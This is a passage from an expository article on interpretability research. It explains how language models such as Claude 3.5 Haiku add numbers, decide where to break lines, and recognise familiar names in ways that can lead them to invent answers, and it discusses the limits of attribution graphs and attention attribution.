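This reuse is evidence against memorised answers, since the model is unlikely to have stored the citation and the sum as one fact. The reuse also shows that the parts work in combinations one would not predict from a list of two-digit sums.

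Haiku describes its method differently. When asked how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that longer conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that it separately learned to add.

### The bag of heuristics

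Before these traces, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models add with a "bag of heuristics". They studied individual neurons in Llama3-8B and three other open models. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late MLP layers were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic.

Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. For example, one neuron relevant to "226 − 68 =" was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promoted numbers in that range. An automatic procedure compared each neuron's activity with patterns such as "the first number is even" or "the result is in this range". It matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern, using a threshold of at least 60% overlap.

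The researchers then switched off all the neurons of one type. On prompts covered by that type's rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other prompts. The model still answered many of the covered prompts correctly, as one would expect if several rules support each answer.

Slightly more neurons were relevant to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer less total support. The errors therefore came from weak or unreliable rules rather than a shortage of applicable ones, which is not how a schoolbook algorithm would fail.

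Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Haiku. In their traces, almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. They describe a "Graph of Heuristics", which has more structure than a bag of heuristics, because their graphs show how early rules feed later ones. Nikankin and colleagues note that a person chose the categories of heuristic, so a neuron may fit a category that isn't the real basis for what it computes.

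### The helix and the Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, they found that the internal state for a number resembles a position on several dials at once, plus a position along a line. They call this shape a helix and write it as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{T}$$

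The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ maps the nine quantities into the model's vector space. The dial with period 10 represents the last digit.

On such dials, adding numbers means adding angles, which gives the Clock algorithm its name. Each step on the ten-hour dial is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, or a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. The dial with period 100 gives the size of the sum in the same way.

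To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with its first number changed, then replaced that number's internal state with the helix's approximation of the original number's state. This raised the score of the original sum's answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true internal state and 3.09 for a polynomial fit of the same size. They also found that attention heads carry the helices of the two numbers to the last token, the middle MLP layers then build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

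They couldn't isolate how the middle layers build the new helix. They suspect an identity such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

This requires multiplication, but an ordinary neuron only adds its inputs, so the Clock algorithm faces the same obstacle as the feature account. In Haiku's traces, lookup features handle this step, but in the Clock account it remains a conjecture. The evidence for a helix of the sum was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, by far the most accurate of the three models. Its MLP neurons multiply two sums together, so the parallelogram constraint doesn't apply to them in the same form, and they may add differently.

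### Whether the two descriptions conflict

The two descriptions can fit the same neuron. Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that promotes every sum ending in 5 as a heuristic. Its activity also peaks at every tenth sum, which makes it a wave of period 10. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the Clock account as complementary to theirs, but they note that some important features in Haiku, such as those for sums that begin with 9, don't fit the periodic description.

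How the parts are organised is still a factual question. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found groups of MLP neurons that each control one digit of the answer, and confirmed this by altering each group separately. It argues that this division is more than a collection of heuristics. But independent groups aren't schoolbook addition either, because in schoolbook addition the tens digit depends on the carry from the units.

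*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a shared intermediate quantity. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" It found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Language models represent the months in a circle, so the model could have counted around that circle instead.

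They tested this by copying part of the model's internal state between prompts. A state taken from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to a question about months. States from plain sums also controlled the answers for weekdays and hours, with at least 40% accuracy in every task. In the other direction, a state taken from the August question made the model complete a plain sum with 14. This worked for over 60% of the month prompts, counting answers that were 100 too high as successes. Even when the model got a month question wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the copied state gave the correct sum of 30 in 63% of interventions, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

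Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The neurons form separate clusters, each computing the sum for one period. At this level the two accounts largely agree. A few neurons follow simple patterns, as in the bag of heuristics, and together they represent the sum as positions on a set of circles, as in the Clock account.

The evidence that these dials control the answer is weaker than the evidence for the shared sum, because steering required scaling them to ten times their normal size. The 28 neurons are unlikely to be the whole mechanism, since Nikankin and colleagues needed more in a closely related model. None of this shows that Haiku adds the same way.

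The method may also stop working outside a limited range. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after training on arithmetic. A probe could read the last digit of each input number but could barely detect the last digit of the sum. Even when the model's internal representation of sums improved, its accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits. The probes couldn't fully distinguish a failure to represent longer numbers from a failure to add them, but in either case the model had not learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

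When Llama-3.1-8B adds, it computes a shared intermediate quantity, as an algorithm would, but it does so with overlapping, approximate parts. Haiku's reuse of the "6 plus 9" feature also suggests an algorithm. The evidence for a fully general algorithm is much weaker.

### Where to break a line

Haiku also does arithmetic that the prompt doesn't mention. Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model that continues them has to predict a newline before any word that would run past the margin. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) traces how Haiku does this.

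In their main example, lines hold at most 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The word "aluminum" and the space before it would bring the total to 51, so Haiku starts a new line. When the prompt gives atomic number 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the total to 46, and Haiku writes it on the same line. The model receives tokens of varying lengths and no picture of the page, so it has to work out the character count, the line width and the length of the coming word.

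In the attribution graph, features for the current character count and features for the width of the previous line together activate features for the number of characters remaining. These combine with a "say aluminum" feature to activate the most influential feature in the graph, which responds when the next word would overrun the line. That feature promotes the newline and suppresses "aluminum".

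Ten features represent the character count, each covering a range. Two were active on the word "called", with ranges of very roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. Their relative strengths give the count more precisely than either range does.

### What the geometry adds

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's internal state for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. In this description, the count is a position on the curve, and the ten features are markers spaced along it.

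The comparison with the margin is much easier to explain with the curve than with individual features. One attention head responds to pairs of features such as "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" and "this line has 35 to 50 so far", and a full account would need a long list of such pairs. Geometrically, the head's weights rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for line width, with a small offset so that each count matches a slightly greater width. When the match is close, the head attends to the previous newline, which signals that the margin is near. This explains why the attention pattern takes the shape it does, which few explanations do, and the same rotation works for any line width.

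One such head can't distinguish all the distances, because its output is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 do. Other heads use different offsets, so they are ambiguous at different distances. The heads' combined output distinguishes all the distances, much as the size and the last digit together identify 95.

For the final decision on whether to break the line, Haiku represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a place with a line break above one without a break 91% of the time. Some errors come from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

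Interventions support the account. Removing the dimensions that contain the count seriously harmed only newline predictions. Replacing the average state for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line before "aluminum". *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar result on the same task: removing the three main directions of the count at one layer sharply increased the error at every width tested. Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that disrupt the count when they appear in the text, which is useful evidence because it involves no artificial internal state.

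Gurnee and colleagues describe the many small pieces in a feature-based explanation as a "complexity tax", which the geometric description reduces. But they needed the features to find the geometry. They had first tried probing and patching without a graph and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The geometric approach also takes researchers a lot of time, and it works better for counts, which they can order and average, than for concepts such as a harmful request.

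Line breaking looks more like an algorithm than addition does. Haiku has distinct variables for the character count, the line width and the characters remaining, and it adapted to every width tested from 15 to 150 characters. But the variables are noisy. Early in the model, probes for the count had a typical error of about five characters.

### How far the two cases are explained

The individual features in addition are the easiest to understand so far, because an operand plot defines each one exactly for two-digit sums. Line breaking is easier to understand as a whole, because a few curves and rotations replace many features, though the reader has to picture a curve in six dimensions.

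Both accounts are faithful in their broad predictions. For the addition account, the best evidence is the swap from 1995 to 1998, and the answer of 91 shows where the predictions stop being reliable. For the line-breaking account, researchers could set the count to chosen values and watch the decision change, which tests the account at many points instead of one.

The diagram for 36 + 59 has no sufficiency score, and neither do Ameisen and colleagues' other diagrams. The 0.91 for line breaking is a measurement, but it covers only the last step, not how the model estimates the remaining space and the next word.

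Asking why the model gave one output rather than another works well in both cases. The account distinguishes "aluminum" from "tin" by length. For the sum, the explanation depends on the alternative. The last-digit route explains why Haiku wrote 95 rather than 94, and the size estimate explains why it didn't write 85.

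## Name recognition and why a model invents an answer

In the addition traces, active features explain the answer. The model favours numbers that end in 5 because the "6 plus 9" features are on. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a famous person, part of the explanation is that the features that would make it decline to answer are off. Lindsey and colleagues traced what switches these features off, and found that the same mechanism can lead the model to invent an answer about someone whose name it recognises.

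### What counts as a suppressed default

A suppressed default is a response that is active unless something switches it off. Some features support the response on almost every prompt of a certain kind, and other features that depend on the prompt's specific content can cancel that support.

A model could refuse by default and answer only when a name seems familiar, or it could answer by default and refuse only when it detects an unfamiliar name. Both mechanisms could produce the same refusals, but researchers can distinguish them by removing the signs of familiarity. That alone should bring back refusal if refusal is the default. If the model answers by default, it should keep answering until something signals that the name is unfamiliar.

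Suppressed features are harder to trace than active ones because attribution graphs normally show only active features. A graph for a correct answer can show why the model chose "basketball" over other sports, but not why it answered at all. Nearly all of the transcoder's features are inactive at any one token, and their inactivity rarely matters.

### Batkin, Jordan and Karpathy

Without chat formatting, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Michael Batkin is an invented name, but "Pickleball" is a sensible guess for a text predictor because such a sentence usually continues with a sport. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, discourages such guesses. When a user asks "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word", Haiku apologises and writes that it can't find a definitive record of him.

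Lindsey and colleagues traced the first token of that apology. One path runs from features related to sport to features that promote the names of sports, but a competing path outweighs it. The competing path centres on "can't answer" features, which are active where an assistant questions the premise of a request or admits that it lacks information. Features that are active in almost any conversation with an assistant directly promote the "can't answer" features, which is the main evidence that refusal is a default. "Unknown name" features also promote them. The "unknown name" features seem to be on by default too, since a generic feature for first names helps activate them.

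When the same question is about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. As in the smaller research model, two paths then support the answer, one specific to Jordan and one that promotes sports in general.

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku gives "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt are active here, though more weakly. They inhibit the "can't answer" features, so Haiku answers with a plausible guess.

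When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study, Haiku replies that it can't confidently do so. Two features that appear to represent unknown names are active, while none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt are.

Invented numbers show how the same "can't answer" feature, with a threshold of 1.0, could end up on or off:

| Input to "can't answer" | Batkin | Jordan | Karpathy |
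|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant features | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "Unknown name" features | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known-entity and known-answer features | 0 | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Result | On | Off | Off |

In this example, Karpathy's name suppresses the feature only half as much as Jordan's does, but that is enough to turn it off. Since the feature is off in both cases, it has the same effect on later computation whether a name suppresses it just enough or far more than needed.

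### How paired prompts exposed the inactive features

The Batkin and Jordan questions differ only in the surname. Comparing them let the researchers focus on features that were active in at least one of the two. The "can't answer" features are prominent in the Batkin graph, so an explanation of the Jordan response should account for why they are absent or weak there.

They could then trace back from those features on the Jordan prompt. An inactive feature still has incoming edges, so once a researcher knows which inactive feature to add to the graph, the method can show what is suppressing it.

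This works only with a second prompt on which the missing behaviour occurs, and one was easy to find here. More generally, asking why a model did not do something requires some idea of what it might have done instead.

### Interventions in both directions

Most of the interventions supported the account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. This fits the idea of two separate paths, because without the refusal the general path still promotes sports in general, but the model has no knowledge of the person to favour a particular one. The same intervention made Haiku invent a paper for Batson, and the effect grew as the researchers increased the strength of the intervention.

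Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made Haiku answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These answers are weaker than a clear refusal, though the instruction to answer in one word may have left little room for an apology. On the Karpathy prompt, inhibiting the known-entity and known-answer features made the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features more active, and with enough inhibition Haiku declined to answer.

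The Karpathy result is good evidence that these features suppressed the refusal. It is weaker evidence about why the answer was wrong, because the same features also suppress refusals when Haiku answers correctly. Haiku invents an answer only if it also lacks the relevant fact, and the researchers inferred that it did from the wrong title, without tracing a failed attempt to recall a paper.

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku decline, although the graph shows them promoting "can't answer". The interventions that did work needed strengths far above the features' natural activation levels. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the features and connections they identified capture only part of the mechanism.

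The intervention may have failed because the Jordan features were still suppressing the refusal. In the table, adding 1.0 from "unknown name" features to the Jordan column gives a total of 0, which is still below the threshold. Work on another family of models suggests another possible reason, involving attention.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found similar features before the Haiku traces. Their paper, *Do I Know This Entity?*, reports them in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeats the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

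They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. They scored each feature by the difference between the shares of known and unknown names on which it was active. To find general features, they chose the feature whose worst score across the four subjects was highest. The best "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter model was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film title "20 Angry Men", but not on the real names.

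They tested these features on the chat version of the model, using 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time, while adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. As in Haiku, the interventions had to be strong, about twice the size of the model's whole internal state at that point. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama.

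The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Their features still controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning connected an existing representation of familiarity to a new response. This would also explain how Haiku can guess "Pickleball" in one format and apologise in another.

Different interventions work best in the two models. Adding the "unknown" feature in Gemma can make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player, but activating "unknown name" features in Haiku did not have this effect for Jordan. Attention may explain part of the difference. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" feature makes the later attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attend less to it. The Haiku experiments held attention patterns at their original values, so the "unknown name" features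 could not have interfered with recall in this way.

### Recognition, recall and self-knowledge

A model recognises a name if its internal state reliably differs between that name and unfamiliar ones. It knows an answer if it gives the correct fact when asked. It knows whether it knows an answer if some internal state tracks whether it can answer the particular question and affects whether it tries. Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, and its known-answer features were active even though it apparently could not recall one of his papers.

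The label "known answer" may therefore be too strong. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness, or whether the model just guesses plausibly from the names involved what it is likely to know. One could test this by asking the model several questions about the same person, only some of which it answers correctly. If the known-answer features were equally active on all of them, they would be tracking the name rather than the answer.

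A model can recognize a name without being able to recall facts about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. Measures of internal activity distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in every model, with AUCs of at least 0.95. But under strict grading, the models gave correct answers for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. Among famous names, the same measures were no better than a simple baseline at separating right answers from wrong ones.

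Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature in a Gemma chat model that partly distinguished questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, with an AUC of 0.73. The feature is active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. It is closer to self-knowledge than name recognition is, but not very accurate. When asked whether they were sure they knew a film or song, the Gemma models leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and adding the recognition features shifted the answer only a little.

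### The same circuit in other models

Many later models show a familiarity signal, but far fewer decline by default. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied twelve models from four families and found that a probe could distinguish real names from invented ones in all four families. In a test of the largest model in each family, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined. The other three gave 1,600 answers each and never declined, so any familiarity signal they have does not lead them to decline. Gemma declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% of the time for cities.

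Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B along a single "familiarity" direction while it answered questions about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. The table combines the obscure and invented names:

| Names | Refusals before steering | Steering towards | Refusals after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | Unfamiliar | 100% |
| Obscure or invented | 73% | Familiar | 0% |

Steering along random directions at the same strengths never produced a refusal, and it turned the output into nonsense at the strengths where familiarity steering had its full effect. This is the clearest evidence that familiarity can control refusal in both directions. Brzezinka points out that it doesn't show the model normally decides this way, because the steering continued through the whole answer and used a direction derived from the same names.

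*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found a division between models when it asked a panel of them to identify people. One group often declined, while another always produced a confident biography. A suppressed refusal cannot explain the second group's invented biographies, because those models show no sign of a refusal to suppress.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe nearly the reverse of Haiku's default. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that nobody could answer, or whose supporting text was missing. For each question they compared the score of the likeliest token that begins an answer with the score of the likeliest one that begins a refusal:

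$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model leans towards answering. The researchers then broke $\Delta$ down into contributions from individual attention heads and MLP layers. On average, support for answering built up through about the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually declined. Components that favour declining mostly acted later, and their correction was often too weak. $\Delta$ stayed positive on 27% of unanswerable questions.

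In these ten chat models, answering looks more like the default than declining does. This counts against the view that chat models in general decline unless something leads them to answer. It doesn't refute the Haiku account, since the models, questions and units of analysis all differ, and many of the questions had nothing to do with unfamiliar names.

Two other tests show how easily an intervention can mislead. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, doubling the Jordan-specific features on the Batkin prompt raised "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. Jordan features might promote basketball in any prompt about sport, so this is weak evidence about suppressed refusals. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found that steering single features did not make a model's refusals better match what it knew. Removing 200 features had a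 much larger effect than removing random ones, but checking the answers showed that it had only made the model worse. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

### How many invented answers this could explain

Nobody appears to have measured what share of invented answers occur because a familiar name suppressed a refusal. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave two open models 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much the prediction changed. If it changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as driven by associations with the name.

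For LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 errors met this test and 7,381 did not, so about 16% of errors relied strongly on the name. The figure for Mistral 7B was about 14%. In LLaMA-3-8B, the share was about 1% for the least popular names and 29% for the most popular. If users mostly ask about well-known people, the share in ordinary use could be closer to 29%.

The Karpathy answer probably belongs with these name-driven errors, because the title suits his field. But the experiment did not test whether the name had suppressed a refusal, so the 16% figure is not an estimate of how common the Haiku mechanism is. The figure also depends on the cut-off, and some correct answers would fall below it.

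Cheang and colleagues show that errors that rely on a person's name are hard to prevent because, inside the model, they look much like correct recall. After the model was trained to decline, it refused only 33% of the questions that had led to these errors, compared with 82% of the questions that had led to other errors. A check based on familiarity would have the same weakness, since it would let through a wrong answer about a famous person as readily as a right one.

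False recognition could lead to the same failure. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of made-up names. If such a claim reflects the model's internal state, known-entity features might suppress a refusal even for a person who doesn't exist.

Other errors need a different explanation. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes between answers a model invents because a fact is missing or inaccessible and mistakes about facts it can recall when asked differently. People make the second kind of mistake when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answer "two", despite knowing that it was Noah. Recognising the story does not prevent this mistake. Fame alone also predicts some errors poorly. In a test of choosing between scientists, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*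 (2026) found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. It attributes the errors to specific associations, such as a link between a person and an award. The test did not involve deciding whether to decline, so it helps explain which wrong answer a model gives but not why it answers at all.

### How far the invented answer is explained

The account is easy to follow, but its feature labels are less certain than those in the addition example. An operand plot can show exactly which sums a feature responds to, but the label "known answer" is an interpretation of examples, and the Karpathy prompt gives some reason to doubt it.

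The account's faithfulness has some support, because it correctly predicts that Haiku can be pushed from declining to inventing an answer and, in the Karpathy case, from inventing one to declining. The failed attempt to make Haiku decline the Jordan question counts against the account, as do the strengths that the successful interventions required. Both also suggest that the named features are far from sufficient, though Lindsey and colleagues give no score for how much of the decision these features account for.

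The account meets the contrastive demand better for some alternatives than for others. It explains well why Haiku named a paper for Karpathy but not for Batson. It doesn't explain why Haiku chose the ImageNet paper over one that Karpathy did write, because the researchers traced why Haiku didn't refuse, not how it chose the title.

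## What made these outputs possible to explain

The cases in the last four sections are not a random sample of what language models write. Ameisen and colleagues focused on prompts where holding the attention patterns fixed did little harm, and they found many others where it made their graphs "essentially useless". The successful cases may therefore share properties that most outputs lack. Six stand out:

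| Condition | Example from the successful cases |
|---|---|
| The prompt is short and one token carries the decision | "Austin" after a one-line prompt |
| The crux lies in features, not in where attention looks | The Texas features favour one capital over the others |
| The input is typical of the training data | A plain question, a line of verse |
| The question is why something happened, not why it didn't | Why Haiku wrote "95" |
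| The concept has features of its own, at the right level of generality | "Texas", "6 plus 9" |
| There is a known answer, a natural substitute and a small set of hypotheses | California in place of Texas |

The crux of a computation is the step that determines which answer the model gives, unlike routine steps such as detecting that the answer should be a number.

This list of conditions comes from a handful of successful explanations, and some of them don't meet every condition. The line-breaking account explains an attention pattern, and the account of the invented answer about Karpathy depends on features that were inactive. The first required an additional geometric analysis, and the second required a second, contrasting prompt. The conditions are therefore better read as helpful than as strictly required.

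A condition may fail because of the tool or because of the output. A better method would remove the tool's limits, but no method would remove the output's limits, which come from what the model wrote or what the reader wants to know about it.

### One token and a short prompt

An attribution graph covers a single output token, so it works best when the reader's question is about one token. This includes even the couplet, where the question is why the line ended in "rabbit". A letter that strikes its reader as cautious is harder to explain this way, because the caution comes from dozens of word choices. Each would need its own graph, and someone would then have to work out what the graphs have in common.

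Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have the same problem. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) partly avoids it by tracing one revealing token, the "Wait" that a reasoning model often writes before it reconsiders. Its graphs cover only what differs between a base model and the reasoning model. The features that contributed most to "Wait" promote backtracking words, and the paper calls them hesitation features. Features that respond to the prompt's formatting also contributed.

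The hesitation features seemed to rely mainly on what the base model already represented, and the graph deliberately leaves out the base model's computation. The trace therefore doesn't show what in the reasoning had looked wrong. Even a complete graph for "Wait" would explain only why the model stopped to reconsider, because the reconsidering itself takes many more tokens.

A decision spread over many tokens is hard to explain because of the output itself, whereas a long prompt is hard more because of the tool, which produces larger graphs for longer prompts. Automatic grouping and labelling may help, but the evidence so far comes from easy material. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports results for short factual prompts and makes no claim about long chains of reasoning.

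### When attention makes the choice

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier token connect directly to "say Sally" features and to the output. According to the graph, the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but the graph doesn't show why the model copied it rather than another earlier word, such as "visiting" or "sad".

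Researchers had already explained this behaviour in much simpler models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Induction heads in these models attend to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current token. At the second "Aunt", the head attends to "Sally" because "Sally" followed the first "Aunt", and then copies it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backwards for explaining this behaviour.

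The same failure occurs on a multiple-choice question whose answer is harder to guess. Haiku was asked in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". The graph traces this to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)" and promotes the letter B. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

Ameisen and colleagues investigated further by hand and found three features that seemed to be active on the correct option. Interventions showed that these "correct answer" features were crucial. The researchers guessed that the features draw attention to the right option, and the model then copies that option's letter. But they couldn't rule out another mechanism, in which the model marks each letter and its year as a pair and uses the mark to find the letter directly.

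Both failures come from the frozen attention patterns, which cause few problems in the Dallas case. There, attention has to bring information about Dallas to the end of the prompt, but whether the model chooses Austin or Sacramento depends on what that information is. In the multiple-choice case, all three letters are available to copy, so the model's choice depends on where it attends.

Frozen attention can also hide part of an otherwise successful trace. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mattered mainly by affecting attention patterns.

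### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover this missing step. For each attention head, the position that draws information is the query, and each position it could draw from is a key. The head gives every key a score:

$$S(q,k) = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite each vector as a sum of feature directions $v$, each multiplied by its activation $a$, plus a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

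$$S(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

where $i$ runs over the features at the query and $j$ over those at the key. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Others had used this idea before, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already examined how single features contribute to attention. Kamath and colleagues explored it in more depth and connected it to attribution graphs.

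With invented numbers, the score that one head gives to "Sally" from the second "Aunt" might break down like this:

| Query side, on the second "Aunt" | Key side, on "Sally" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 2.4 |
| "Aunt" | "First name" | 0.9 |
| Bias | "First name" | 0.3 |
| All other pairs | | −0.1 |
| Score | | 3.5 |

Researchers also need to know which attention heads matter for a given edge. This is hard in a transcoder graph, where an edge can span several layers. In a model with ten heads per layer, information can pass through any one head or bypass them all at each layer, so it could cross three layers by 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 routes.

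Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using features from the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T}\, O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

The matrices $O_h$ and $V_h$ determine what the head copies, and the last factor is how strongly the target's position $p_t$ attends to the source's position $p_s$. With this change, edges that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt in question.

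### What attention attribution recovers

In the "Aunt Sally" case, the important heads combine two rules of thumb, attending to any name and specifically to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as such a name by carrying information to it from the first "Aunt". These earlier heads match "first name" features with features for titles that come before names. This explanation resembles the older account of induction, but it also specifies what the heads attend to.

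Kamath and colleagues tested this by altering the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the relevant heads use them to compute attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the rest, so they suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending to "Sally".

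For the multiple-choice question, the new graphs support much of the original guess. The attention heads that carry the letter B tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and they report that this validated the mechanism.

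They then tried to trace the "correct answer" features. These seemed to depend on features for 1945 as the year the war ended and on features for the question's mention of the end of the war. Error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the trace came closer to explaining how Haiku determined the correct answer but remained incomplete.

The clearest gain comes from a question whose answer the researchers could hardly explain with frozen attention. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes", and if the color is changed to red, it answers "No". The researchers found no clear evidence for the process they had expected, in which the model recalls that bananas are yellow and then compares that with the stated color.

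One set of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and another does this when they clash. The first set leads to features for plausible statements, and the second to features for discordant ones. Much the same "banana" features feed into both, so a graph with frozen attention would do little to explain why the answers differ. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the information that determines where these heads attend, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

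The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", they respond to whether 18 and 23 are 5 apart, and again there was no clear sign that the model first works out 23. The original method would probably have missed this way of checking statements.

### What it still leaves out

How much attention a position gets depends on its score relative to the scores of other positions. With the invented score of 3.5, "Sally" gets 88% of the attention if the only other position scores 1.5, but only 50% if the other position also scores 3.5. The contributions to the score of "Sally" are the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can compute contributions at every position, but a person still has to look through them to find out why the model did not attend elsewhere.

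The method also leaves out much of the effect of word order. If a text mentioned two aunts, a reader would probably expect the model to copy the more recent name. Many models add positional information within the attention calculation, where features of the residual stream don't capture it. The researchers left the role of word order in the "Aunt Sally" case for later work.

The number of pairs is also a practical problem. Two hundred active features at each of two positions would give 40,000 pairs for every head. A few large pairs may usually be enough, but in a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", two unrelated pairs contributed independently, along with several smaller effects. Still, the difficulty of explaining attention is mostly a limit of the tool, and this later work has already removed part of that limit.

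### Unusual inputs and responses that never came

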